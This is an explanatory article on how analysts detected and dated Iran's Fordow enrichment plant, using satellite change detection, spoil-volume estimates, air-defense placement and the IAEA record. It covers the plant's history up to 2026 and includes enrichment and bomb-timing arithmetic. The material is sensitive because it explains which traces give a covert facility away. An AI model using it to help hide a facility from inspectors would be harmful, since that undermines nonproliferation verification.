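# How Western intelligence tracked the construction of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, and whether a hidden data center would leave similar traces

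## The plant, its purpose and its history

The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built in tunnels under a mountain about 20 km north of Qom. On 25 September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building it in secret. American officials said the same day that their intelligence agencies had known of the site for several years but had become highly confident only in 2009 that Iran meant it for enrichment (Crail, *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*). Its detection raises the questions of which traces give a hidden facility away and whether a secret data center, which also needs a lot of power and cooling, would leave the same ones.

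### How enrichment works

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of the isotope uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is classed as low-enriched, and weapon-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

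Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Operators convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a cylinder that spins at very high speed. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly less than 1 percent heavier than those containing uranium-235 and concentrate a little more near the wall, so the gas near the axis has slightly more uranium-235 than the gas fed in. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, each cascade had 164 centrifuges in 2009.

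The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and most of the enrichment work comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.5 percent enrichment the ratio is 28 to one, and at 90 percent there is one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Enriching to 3.5 percent already removes four-fifths of the uranium-238, so a stock of reactor fuel is much closer to a weapon than the percentages suggest.

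Engineers measure this work in separative work units. They assign each kilogram of uranium a value V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)], where *x* is the fraction of uranium-235. The separative work is the total value of the product and the depleted leftovers, minus the total value of the feed. A given type of centrifuge does a roughly fixed number of units a year, so the number of machines largely determines what a plant can make.

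### The site and its capacity

Fordow's tunnels lie on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to the American account in Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks declared nuclear sites, first went inside on 26 and 27 October 2009. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that they found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with no centrifuges yet, and verified that Iran was building it to hold 16 cascades with a total of about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the inspectors that it planned to install only its oldest centrifuge model, the IR-1, but could refit the plant for more advanced ones.

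The US government's talking points for the day of the disclosure, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* (Iran Watch, 2009), called Fordow a "small, covert uranium enrichment site". It was small compared with Natanz, which Iran designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. One of the American officials whom Crail quoted said that Fordow's 3,000 made no commercial sense.

Iran estimated that Natanz produced 924 kg of low-enriched UF6 between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009, and just under 4,000 of its centrifuges were enriching at the end of that period. UF6 is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so at the same rate the 3,000 centrifuges planned for Fordow would make roughly half a tonne of low-enriched uranium a year. A large power reactor needs about 20 tonnes a year, so Fordow would have had to run for some forty years to fuel one reactor for a year.

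The result is very different for a weapon. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Making that much takes about 4,500 separative work units from natural uranium, or about 1,500 from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent. If the Natanz product was enriched to about 3.5 percent, each machine there did a little over half a unit that year, so 3,000 such machines at Fordow would have done around 1,700 units a year. At that rate, Fordow would have needed between two and three years per bomb starting from natural uranium, or a little under one year starting from low-enriched uranium.

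American officials estimated that the plant could make enough uranium for "a bomb or two" per year in Crail's account, and for about one in Iran Watch's. Outside experts disagreed about its capacity. The Federation of American Scientists calculated in November 2009 that the plant was too small to be useful for either civilian reactors or weapons. A week later the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute), a Washington research group that studies satellite images of nuclear sites, concluded that Fordow could make up to twice as much weapon-grade uranium as the Federation had calculated. A twofold difference is not surprising, since the choice of feed alone changes the estimate threefold and nobody outside Iran could know how well the centrifuges would run. On any of these figures the plant was much better suited to making a weapon than to fueling a reactor, although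 the Federation had a point, since a government in a hurry for an arsenal would probably have built a bigger plant.

### Safeguards and the case for a secret plant

Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 1974. The agreement requires Iran to account for its nuclear material, hand over design information for each facility and let inspectors verify both. It does not forbid enrichment. It is meant to ensure that inspectors would notice in time if Iran diverted material to weapons. For uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, the goal is to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

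Iran had also concealed Natanz until opposition groups exposed it in 2002, as Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* recounts. By 2009 the IAEA was watching it closely. The agency had cameras and seals on the cascades and the uranium, took dust samples that would reveal any enrichment above the declared level, and had made 31 unannounced inspections since March 2007. To make weapon-grade uranium there, Iran would have had to expel the inspectors, which would have revealed what it was doing. American officials suggested that Iran built Fordow to avoid this problem by enriching uranium at a plant the inspectors did not know about.

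The weak spot in their argument is the supply of UF6 to feed the plant. One bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium takes about 1,300 kg of low-enriched UF6. Natanz had made 1,763 kg by the end of October 2009, but inspectors kept track of it and of the natural UF6 at Isfahan. A wholly secret route to a bomb would have required a secret source of UF6 as well as a secret enrichment plant. Alternatively, Iran might have expelled the inspectors and trucked its declared uranium into the mountain, where airstrikes could not easily reach it. The protection of the rock would then have mattered at least as much as secrecy.

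Iran gave a different reason in a letter of 28 October 2009. It wrote that Natanz was under threat of military attack, so the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the civilian body in charge of the program, had asked for a protected site where enrichment could continue if an attack came. The attack on Natanz in June 2025 showed that this fear was reasonable. The fear explains why Iran built the plant inside a mountain better than it explains why Iran kept the plant secret, since rock protects a plant whether or not inspectors know about it. Secrecy might still have offered some protection, however, because an attacker can't bomb a site it hasn't found.

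The American government still held to its 2007 intelligence estimate that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003. It said the information on Fordow did not contradict that estimate, and it did not say that Iran had restarted work on a bomb. The IAEA told Iran that it still had questions about the plant's purpose and its place in the nuclear program.

### The dispute over Code 3.1

Code 3.1, a clause in the technical arrangements that go with a state's safeguards agreement, sets how early the state must tell the IAEA about a new plant. The original version asked for design information normally no later than 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material, so a state could build almost an entire plant in secret without breaking the rule. Modified Code 3.1 closed that gap by requiring the state to report as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever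 comes first, and to send fuller information as the design develops. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) restates these requirements.

Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was going back to the old one, and it based its defense in 2009 on this change. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that the rules required six months' notice before gas went into the centrifuges, and that Iran had given eighteen. Under the old clause he was right, because Iran notified the agency on 21 September 2009 of a plant it expected to run in 2011.

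The IAEA replied that the old clause no longer applied. Its legal adviser had stated in March 2009 that such provisions could change only if both parties agreed, and the agency had not agreed. Under that interpretation, the modified rule bound Iran throughout. The agency added that even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it claimed, its failure to report the plant until September 2009 was "inconsistent with its obligations".

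That claimed date falls just after the March 2007 announcement, and the IAEA had reasons to doubt it. Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the agency that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted that the modified rule applied. Iran replied that the site had started out as a general-purpose shelter, so the age of the tunnels alone does not settle whether the claimed date is true. The agency has the stronger legal argument, since a duty to give early notice is of little use if a state can cancel it by letter before it starts to build. As long as Iran kept to the old clause, anyone who wanted to learn of a new plant before its last months of construction had to find it without relying on Iran to declare it.

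### From the first digging to 2026

Fordow was an unfinished shell in 2009. It became one of Iran's most important enrichment plants and was later bombed, and no inspector has entered it since the bombing. Most of the dates from 2015 to 2025 below are in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

- **2002–2004:** Satellite images show the first construction at the site.
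- **2006:** Construction resumes.
- **March 2007:** Iran announces that it no longer applies Modified Code 3.1.
- **Second half of 2007:** By Iran's account, the AEOI receives the site and starts to build the plant.
- **21 September 2009:** Iran writes to the IAEA that it is building a second enrichment plant.
- **25 September 2009:** The United States, Britain and France expose the plant.
- **26–27 October 2009:** IAEA inspectors enter it for the first time.
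- **January 2012:** The IAEA confirms that Iran has begun to enrich uranium at Fordow, to as much as 20 percent.
- **14 July 2015:** Iran and six powers conclude a nuclear deal, in which Iran agrees not to enrich uranium at Fordow for 15 years.
- **16 January 2016:** The deal takes effect.
- **8 May 2018:** The United States withdraws from it.
- **November 2019:** Iran resumes enrichment at Fordow.
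- **23 February 2021:** Iran drops its last commitments under the deal and again stops applying Modified Code 3.1.
- **November 2022:** Iran begins to enrich to 60 percent at Fordow.
- **10 June 2025:** IAEA inspectors make their last visit.
- **22 June 2025:** The United States bombs the plant, during a 12-day Israeli and American campaign.
- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel begin new attacks on Iran.
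- **13 November 2026:** The IAEA reports that Iran still keeps inspectors out of every site bombed in June 2025.

By the time of that last visit, Fordow was producing uranium enriched to 5, 20 and 60 percent. Iran had also begun using newer centrifuges there, an option it had mentioned in 2009. One of the plant's two units had been running on up to 870 IR-6 centrifuges, and on 12 June 2025 Iran said it would install more in the other unit. Ten days later, American aircraft dropped 12 bunker-buster bombs on the mountain, hitting it at the two ventilation shafts. The IAEA, judging from satellite images, expected "very significant damage".

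The site has been quiet since. Iranian officials have said that damage at Natanz and Fordow has stopped the country's uranium enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reports that soil still filled all the tunnel entrances and the bomb holes in images of 2 November 2025. It concludes that a brief burst of work in late July, with new roads and a crane, was probably a damage assessment. In February 2026 the IAEA noted some activity at Fordow in commercial satellite images but could not confirm its purpose without access, much as Western analysts could not before 2009.

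The fighting of 2026 seems to have changed little at the plant itself. According to Ynet, strikes in the area mainly targeted air defenses and a nearby research center. Images that the American company Vantor took between 21 and 30 June 2026 still showed blocked entrances, with mounds of earth and obstacles on the approach roads, according to *صور الأقمار الصناعية تكشف نشاطا إيرانيا قرب منشآت نووية* (2026) from the Egyptian news site Vetogate. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) likewise described little movement at Fordow in early July.

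It is unclear whether Fordow still holds enriched uranium. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that as much as 80 kg of it could be at Fordow, but nobody has confirmed this. The Institute (2026) complained in June that the IAEA's latest report gave no information on Fordow as a place where such material might be entombed. The agency has little information to give, since Iran had provided neither information about its declared facilities nor access to them, as its director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States made the same complaint to the board that month in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), and added that Iran was still not applying Modified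 Code 3.1 while it continued to develop new facilities.

One of those facilities is another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit the next morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex there, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material.

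## Excavation and the dating of the tunnels

Digging a tunnel leaves traces on the surface that satellites can photograph. Workers have to carry out the broken rock and dump it, build roads for the trucks, and store steel and cement near the entrance. Commercial satellites photographed these traces at Fordow several times between 2004 and 2009, and analysts later used the images to work out when Iran had built the site. The dates mattered because, until March 2007, Iran accepted that it had to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one.

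### How analysts date a tunnel

The basic technique is change detection, in which an analyst compares images of one place from different dates. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, describes the work as a series of questions. The analyst first asks what an object is and where it is, judging by its size, shape, shadow and surroundings, and then compares images over time to find when it appeared. The question of why it is there comes later and is harder to answer.

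Satellite images are hard to line up in the mountains. Satellites photograph a site from different angles, so a hillside seems to shift from one image to the next even if nobody has touched it. Ogle Earth's *Qum nuclear site redux* (2009) describes an attempt to lay two 2009 images of Fordow over an older one in Google Earth. The images matched on the plain but diverged on the higher ground, where the tunnels are. Analysts have to account for such shifts before they can identify real changes.

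Roads are often an early trace of tunnel construction. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *New Tunnel Construction at Mountain Adjacent to the Natanz Enrichment Complex*, inferred a tunnel from two unfinished roads up a mountain, although they could not readily see its entrance, or portal. Once crews are cutting rock, the excavated material, or spoil, piles up outside. Spoil is especially useful for dating because it stays in place. A truck appears in an image only if it is outside when the satellite passes, but the loads it has dumped since the previous image are usually still there.

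Crews may also roof over a tunnel's portal, widen it for larger machines and finally bury the entrance structure under earth. Meanwhile, staging areas, the open yards where contractors keep supplies, fill with materials for lining or enlarging the tunnels. Near the end, the spoil may disappear. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, observed this in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, another Iranian tunnel complex, near Natanz. Its *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) reports that crews were flattening and removing spoil and laying concrete on the roads, which suggested that the work had moved from digging to construction inside the mountain.

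To date the start of construction, an analyst looks for the last image without visible work and the first image with it. The work began between the two, and the time between them is the uncertainty. The later image can narrow this range a little, because a yard full of materials suggests an earlier start than an almost empty one. But an image without visible work doesn't prove that none was under way. A crew lining a finished tunnel, for example, produces no spoil and may leave little outside.

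Resolution, roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers, limits what an analyst can recognize. It was 80 cm in an image of Fordow from February 2000, 60 cm in one from January 2009 and 50 cm in one from September 2009. A portal 10 m wide spans about 12 pixels in the coarsest of these images and 20 in the finest, so it is fairly easy to spot. A truck 3 m wide is only five pixels across at 60 cm, and a bag of cement is about one pixel or less. An analyst can see a stack or a shed at a building site but has to guess at its contents. Pabian recommends labeling such guesses "suspect" for low confidence, "possible" for medium and "probable" for higher.

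Analysts can misidentify even large features. The structures in the January 2009 image were tunnel portals, but GlobalSecurity.org's *Qom (Ghom)* concluded that they more likely belonged to a power station. It counted four to six openings, each big enough for vehicles, and reasonably considered it improbable that the facility needed so many.

The gaps between images were an even greater limit at Fordow. An image records a single moment, usually in mid-morning, when most commercial satellites pass over. The IAEA said in February 2010 that its satellite images of an Iranian heavy-water plant, which it could monitor no other way, showed only what was happening when they were taken. In early 2000 just one commercial satellite had a resolution better than two meters. By 2015 there were nearly 30, according to Pabian, and Planet Labs was planning to photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution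 of three meters, at which a truck is a few pixels long.

The public record of Fordow before 2009 is much thinner than that of more recent sites, and gaps of a year or more are now unlikely at a site that anyone is watching. For Pickaxe Mountain, CSIS used six years of radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. Undisturbed desert looks dark on radar and hard surfaces look bright, so new roads and buildings stand out. The War Zone's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* describes satellite images that showed vehicles at the tunnel portals of Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025, in the days before the American strikes, apparently sealing the entrances with earth.

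### The images from 2000 to 2009

Most of the public series comes from Paul Brannan, who analyzed satellite images for the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute). He bought older images from the archives of two American companies, DigitalGlobe and GeoEye, and found others in Google Earth. He published most of them on 5 November 2009 in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan 2009), and added the June 2006 image on 18 November in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan 2009).

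| Date of image | What it shows at the site |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | No portals |
| 6 June 2004 | Two covered portals and a spoil pile |
| 24 March 2005 | The same portals and pile, with little progress |
| 30 January 2006 | Little difference from 2004 and 2005 |
| 10 June 2006 | No renewed construction |
| 17 or 19 June 2007 | Many construction materials beside the portals and in a staging area, and possible cement storage in another |
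| January 2009 | Much more construction and excavation |
| 26 and 27 September 2009 | Work still under way, with earth over the portals and a cover over a new excavation |

Iran built the first portals between the dates of the first two images. Satellite Imaging Corporation's *Satellite Maps Iran’s Hidden Nuclear Site* dates the earlier image to 5 February 2000, and the second was taken four years and four months later. The public images don't narrow this further. The IAEA dated the start of the original digging to 2002, using commercial images it had acquired itself.

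Four images from June 2004 to June 2006 show the same two portals and no obvious new work. There could have been a short burst of activity between images, but the spoil pile would have had to look much the same afterward. Large-scale digging in those two years is therefore very unlikely, unless Iran was trucking the rock somewhere else. Iran could still have worked inside the existing tunnels without leaving visible signs on the surface.

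By June 2007 the yards were full of materials, which Brannan thought Iran used to turn a fairly small tunnel into a much larger industrial facility inside the mountain. The next public image dates from about nineteen months later, when the excavation was already far along. The public images therefore miss most of the heavy digging and don't show whether Iran dug steadily or mostly in one year.

The images from 2009 were taken closer together and show the entrances nearing completion. Ogle Earth's *Iran nuclear site candidate satellite images from 2009* (2009) compared images from January and September and noted that builders were covering both portals with earth by September. Analysts at Jane's, a defense publisher, saw that the main entrance was still under construction early in the year and later became a building set against the mountain. Quarrying equipment stood nearby, according to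 Satellite Imaging Corporation. Builders don't usually bury an entrance while they still need it for heavy hauling, so they had probably removed most of the rock by then. This fits the inspectors' finding a month later that the plant was at an advanced stage of construction.

### Narrowing the start date

On 29 September 2009, four days after the disclosure, the Institute could say only that the large works had begun after March 2005. Its next image was from January 2009, nearly four years later. Archive images from January 2006 and June 2007 then reduced the gap to about 16 and a half months, which the Institute gave as 18. Within seven weeks of the September statement, a third archive image, from 10 June 2006, had reduced it to 12 months.

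The brief of 18 November dates the 2007 image to 17 June in its text but to 19 June in the caption. The caption in the earlier brief also has 19 June, so that date is more likely correct. Brannan described the image as "almost two weeks" before the second half of the year, which fits the 19th slightly better. The two-day difference does not affect his conclusions.

The Institute's one-year window for the start of construction was too wide to settle the legal dispute. Iran's letter suspending modified Code 3.1 was dated 29 March 2007. If construction began before then, Iran would have had to report the plant even under its own reading of its obligations. Inter Press Service's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) argued that a start after the letter would suggest that Iran meant to stay within the rules. Nearly ten months of the window fall before the letter and less than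 three months after it.

The quantity of materials in the June 2007 image makes an earlier start somewhat more likely. Brannan judged that work had been going on for at least several weeks and possibly for months. If it had been only several weeks, work could have started in April or May, just after the letter. A senior American official told reporters that construction had begun before Iran renounced the rule but, according to Inter Press Service, declined three times to say when.

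The Institute for Science and International Security did much better with a tunnel at Isfahan, next to a declared uranium plant that outside analysts were already watching. Its *New Satellite Images Show Tunnel Construction at Esfahan Facility in Iran* (February 2005) dated the start of digging to September or October 2004. The tunnel near Natanz was also beside a known site, and the Institute reported on it within a month of the image of 11 June 2007. Archive images can date a site very well once analysts know its location. DigitalGlobe photographed Fordow about a week after the Natanz image, but the Institute did not publish the picture until November 2009, after governments had announced the plant.

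### The competing start dates

Iranian officials gave two different dates for the start of work on the plant. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), said at a news conference on 29 September 2009 that his agency had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008 to begin work, Inter Press Service reported. A month later, Iran told the IAEA that work had begun in the second half of 2007. The June 2007 image shows that major building work was under way before either date.

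Brannan concluded that Iran's statement to the IAEA was inaccurate. His argument is strong, but it assumes that the materials were for the enrichment plant. Iran maintained that the site had started out as a shelter, so it could have replied that the military brought in the cement for that shelter and handed over the site a few weeks later. Satellite images could not have ruled this out, because they don't show who owned the cement.

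Such a reply would have been hard to believe, because the military would have had to revive a site that had been quiet for at least two years, fill its yards, and then hand it over almost immediately. The IAEA could have tested the story against documents, and it asked for the original design drawings and for access to the companies involved. By February 2010 Iran had not answered the IAEA's latest request.

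The IAEA's chronology was less favorable to Iran. It put the work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. If it is right, the Institute's image of 10 June 2006 implies that work restarted in the second half of 2006 or slightly earlier, at least three months before the letter on Code 3.1. That would contradict Iran's account of when work resumed, though again not necessarily its account of what the work was for. The IAEA's report did not include the images or describe what they showed, so outsiders could not check how well they supported the date.

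Some governments dated the design work to 2006, and the website of the village of Fordow gave the same year for the start of construction. Barzashka and Oelrich warn in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* that the website may not be very trustworthy, and it also placed the plant on the wrong side of Qom.

Diplomats with access to IAEA information said that Iran had started building the enrichment plant itself in 2002, paused in 2004 and resumed in 2006. Southeast Missourian's *Diplomats say Iran nuclear processing plant 7 years old* points out that these years match those in which Iran's nuclear program was exposed, Iran suspended enrichment and Iran resumed it. The match suggests that the site was meant for enrichment from the start, because work on an ordinary military shelter would have had no reason to stop when enrichment did. But the match is not exact, since the site was still quiet five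 months after Iran announced in January 2006 that it would resume enrichment research. New design work might explain the delay, but so might a decision in 2006 to take over a tunnel that the military had finished with.

The Institute at first favored the explanation that Iran had reused an existing tunnel. Brannan (2009) argued in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran* that the site had originally been a military tunnel facility and that the AEOI had chosen it sometime after March 2005. He cited the slow pace of work in 2004 and 2005 and the site's resemblance to many others on Iranian military land. He told Inter Press Service that there were hundreds of such sites, although he allowed that a link between the early work and enrichment was "technically possible". Barzashka and Oelrich likewise expected that Iran might say it had only been digging a hole in a mountain and had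 decided much later to put centrifuges in it.

The images don't show whether Iran reused existing tunnels or planned an enrichment plant from the beginning, because either history would produce two portals and a spoil pile by 2004, a pause, and then much larger works. In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) later described the same June 2004 image as showing an enrichment site well under construction, because captured Iranian documents dated the project to 2002.

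Images are even less help in establishing when Iran decided to build the plant, which was the most important question under modified Code 3.1. Brannan noted that Iran could have made the decision at any time before the first visible work, and asked Iran to give the IAEA documents that would date it.

### How much rock came out

Spoil can also give a rough idea of how much space there is underground. The volume of loose rock from a tunnel is

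*V* = *L* × *W* × *H* × *s*,

where *L*, *W* and *H* are the tunnel's length, width and height, and *s* is the swelling factor. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock because there are gaps between the pieces.

Albright and colleagues found a design drawing for Fordow with a main hall 250 m long and 13 m wide. If the hall is 8 m high and the rock swells by half (*s* = 1.5), the solid volume is 250 × 13 × 8 = 26,000 cubic meters and the loose volume is 39,000 cubic meters. A large dump truck carrying 20 cubic meters would need 1,950 trips to remove it, or six to seven trips a day over 300 working days. An image from a satellite passing once in mid-morning might easily show no truck. The pile would be much harder to miss, because at an average depth of 5 m it would cover 7,800 square meters, slightly more than a soccer field.

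The result is sensitive to both assumptions. A height of 6 m and a factor of 1.4 give about 27,000 cubic meters, while 10 m and 1.6 give 52,000. An arched roof instead of a flat one would reduce the original figure by about a sixth. The calculation leaves out the entrance and side tunnels, so the whole complex must have produced considerably more spoil than the hall alone.

The most detailed published estimate of the actual pile is far larger. It came from a blog reader with a civil engineering background who called himself Blowback, and Ogle Earth reprinted it. He took the 2005 pile to have an average area of 12,000 square meters and an average depth of 9 m, or about 110,000 cubic meters. He guessed that the newer pile was four times as big, which brought the total to 550,000 cubic meters. He used a swelling factor of 1.4 to convert this loose rock to about 400,000 cubic meters of solid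 rock.

His total is 14 times the spoil from the main hall. Even the 2005 pile would be nearly three times the hall's spoil, and Iran had probably not yet done most of the digging. Some of the excess came from the other tunnels and from a large open excavation outside, which one analyst measured at 4,180 square meters. If that excavation was 8 m deep, it alone would have produced about 50,000 cubic meters of loose rock, more than the hall did.

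The rest is probably error, most of it likely in the depth, which an analyst has to infer because only a pile's outline can be measured directly. Shadows often help with buildings but are less useful for loose rock, which settles at a slope of 35 to 40 degrees. A pile casts no shadow when the sun's angle is steeper than its sides, and in late September the mid-morning sun at Qom is about 50 degrees high. Blowback calculated the depth by assuming a slope of 45 degrees. An error of one meter in depth across the 2005 pile would change the volume by 12,000 cubic meters, almost a third of the spoil from the hall. The pile also lay on uneven ground, so nobody can tell its depth accurately without knowing the shape of the hillside beneath it.

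Blowback said his figures were probably right only to an order of magnitude, which is too imprecise for judging a plant's capacity. He assumed that the newer pile came from a chamber 6 m high, which would have had a floor of more than 50,000 square meters. At the 1.4 square meters per centrifuge that analysts derived from Natanz, such a chamber could hold over 35,000 centrifuges, but the IAEA found a plant built for about 3,000.

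In *How Much Dirt?* (2009), Geoff Forden, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked in the opposite direction. He started with the announced 3,000 centrifuges and calculated that they needed about 17,290 cubic meters of space, assuming a ceiling 4 m high. With a swelling factor of 1.4, digging out that space would make about 24,000 cubic meters of spoil. He then checked whether the new pile in the images could have that volume, but he could not tell whether the pile was a solid wedge of earth or only a ridge along the wedge's outer edge. To hold that much spoil, a ridge 115 m long would have to be about 8 m high, which seemed to him to match the picture.

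Forden rejected the wedge because he calculated that the spoil would be only 4 cm deep, but he seems to have made an arithmetic error. At that depth, 24,000 cubic meters would cover 0.6 square kilometers, and a wedge with an outer edge of 115 m would have to be about 10 km long to cover that area. If the wedge was 200 m long, the spoil would be about 2 m deep, which is harder to dismiss. Forden's result therefore shows that the pile was compatible with 3,000 centrifuges, but it does little to exclude a larger plant. His figure for the new spoil and Blowback's differ by a factor of 18, although both men used the same public images.

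Analysts also cannot tell the shape of an excavation from the volume of its spoil. Fordow's centrifuge halls were deep inside the mountain, and the two covered structures of 2005 hid tunnel portals. Forden (2009), in *Cut and Cover*, concluded instead that there were no tunnels and that Iran had dug pits, built halls in them and was burying the halls under soil. He took the two structures for halls of 1,000 square meters each and the new excavation of 4,180 square meters for the main centrifuge hall, with room for 2,900 machines. The spoil seemed to match the pit, partly because a pit and a tunnel of the same size produce the same amount of rock. CSIS warns of a similar problem at Pickaxe Mountain, where tunnels running upward, downward or horizontally would leave similar piles, so analysts cannot tell from the spoil how deep the facility is.

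Ogle Earth suggested in September 2009 that intelligence services would use the mound of excavated rock to estimate the minimum size of the space inside the mountain. To do that, an analyst must know how deep the mound is and subtract the rock that came from open cuts. It is easier to see whether a mound has grown between two images than to measure its volume in either one, so the mound at Fordow was more useful for dating the digging than for working out what Iran had dug.

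## Air defenses, ventilation shafts, power and cooling

Crews remove rock only during construction, but an underground plant needs air, power and cooling for as long as it runs. An owner who expects an air attack will also want air defenses. Much of this equipment has to stand on the surface, where satellites can photograph it. At Fordow, public accounts credit only the air defenses, among this equipment, with helping to reveal the site. Outside analysts identified the ventilation shafts after the September 2009 disclosure, when they already knew where the tunnels were and what they were for.

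### Air defenses

In 2006 Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery, a unit of guns or missile launchers, to the mountain. According to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, the CIA noticed the move, which first drew Western intelligence agencies to the site. TIME had interviewed the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, but does not identify its source for the information about the battery.

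Western officials gave a similar account in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. The Revolutionary Guards had set up missiles at the base of the mountain. While analysts were trying to find out what the missiles protected, satellite images began to show extensive digging. The agencies then checked the site more often, although it was still one of several under suspicion.

Air defenses are hard to hide. Radar can't work through rock or a roof, so a battery usually stands in the open, with tracks linking its spread-out launchers. Receivers on aircraft and satellites can also pick up the radar's signal. Foreign air forces monitor such batteries because their pilots would have to avoid or destroy them, so a new one beside a mountain may attract attention even if nobody suspects a nuclear plant there.

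Batteries are also scarce, so their positions show roughly what a country values most. Suppose a country has 300 tunnel sites on military land, ten of them very important, and it places batteries at eight of those ten and at ten of the other 290. An analyst who picks a tunnel at random has a 3 percent chance of finding an important one. Among the 18 defended tunnels, the chance is 44 percent. But a battery doesn't show whether the tunnel holds centrifuges, missiles or a command post. At Fordow, analysts kept debating the site's purpose long after they had noticed the battery.

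Other accounts put less weight on the battery. A senior American intelligence official quoted in Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* said the digging was the clear sign from spy satellites. This is compatible with TIME's version, since the battery could have drawn attention to the mountain and the digging could have kept it there.

Global Issues' *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* (2010) casts doubt on the idea that the air-defense battery was the first clue to Fordow. It points out that an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, had already named the tunnel complex as a nuclear site, so Iranian leaders must have expected foreign agencies to watch it. The article reports that systematic satellite surveillance began in 2006 and the battery arrived afterward, and takes this as a sign that Iran knew about the surveillance.

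The two versions differ on the order of events within a single year. Dated images of the battery's arrival would show which is right, but no government has released any. The commercial images fit the officials' account that the battery came before the digging, because they show no new construction as late as 10 June 2006 and yards full of materials a year later. These images don't show when the surveillance began.

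Iran may also have known that foreigners were watching the mountain and still expected to keep the plant secret. According to Albright and colleagues, only the most senior officials of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) knew about the plant. An air-defense battery shows that a site is important, but Iran could reasonably have hoped that the rock would hide why.

The battery also raises doubts about Iran's chronology. Iran said that the AEOI received the site in the second half of 2007, but the battery arrived in 2006, at least six months earlier. Iran had hundreds of tunnel sites and could not have given each one a battery, so this site probably had some special importance before the handover date Iran gave, although the military might have been defending an ordinary shelter or its own base.

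Iran could have protected the mountain less conspicuously. Long-range missiles stationed near Qom could have covered both the city and the plant. Iran could also have put batteries beside empty tunnels to mislead analysts, although that would have left fewer for places that needed them. Or it could have left the mountain undefended and relied on secrecy and rock. Each choice is a gamble on whether the enemy already knows about the site, because a battery is most useful once the site has been found but may reveal it before then.

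After the disclosure, Iran no longer had a secret to protect. Analysts at Jane's marked a surface-to-air missile site on an image taken the next day. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Iran Reinforces the Aerial Defense Around Its Nuclear Facilities* reports that Iran formed an air defense group in 2009 specifically to protect the plant and later opened a command center for it at Fordow. At the opening, the commander of Iran's air defenses boasted that no enemy could even think of attacking. By then, Iran wanted foreign governments to notice the defenses. They did not prevent the American strike of June 2025, although Israel had been attacking air defenses across Iran for nine days by then.

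### Why a tunnel needs shafts

People and machines use up or foul the air in a closed tunnel. During construction, explosives and diesel engines produce toxic fumes. Once a plant is running, its equipment gives off heat. Operators of an enrichment plant also have to guard against leaks of uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, a poisonous and corrosive gas. Fans therefore have to bring in fresh air at one place and push out stale air at another, far enough away that the intake does not draw the exhaust back in.

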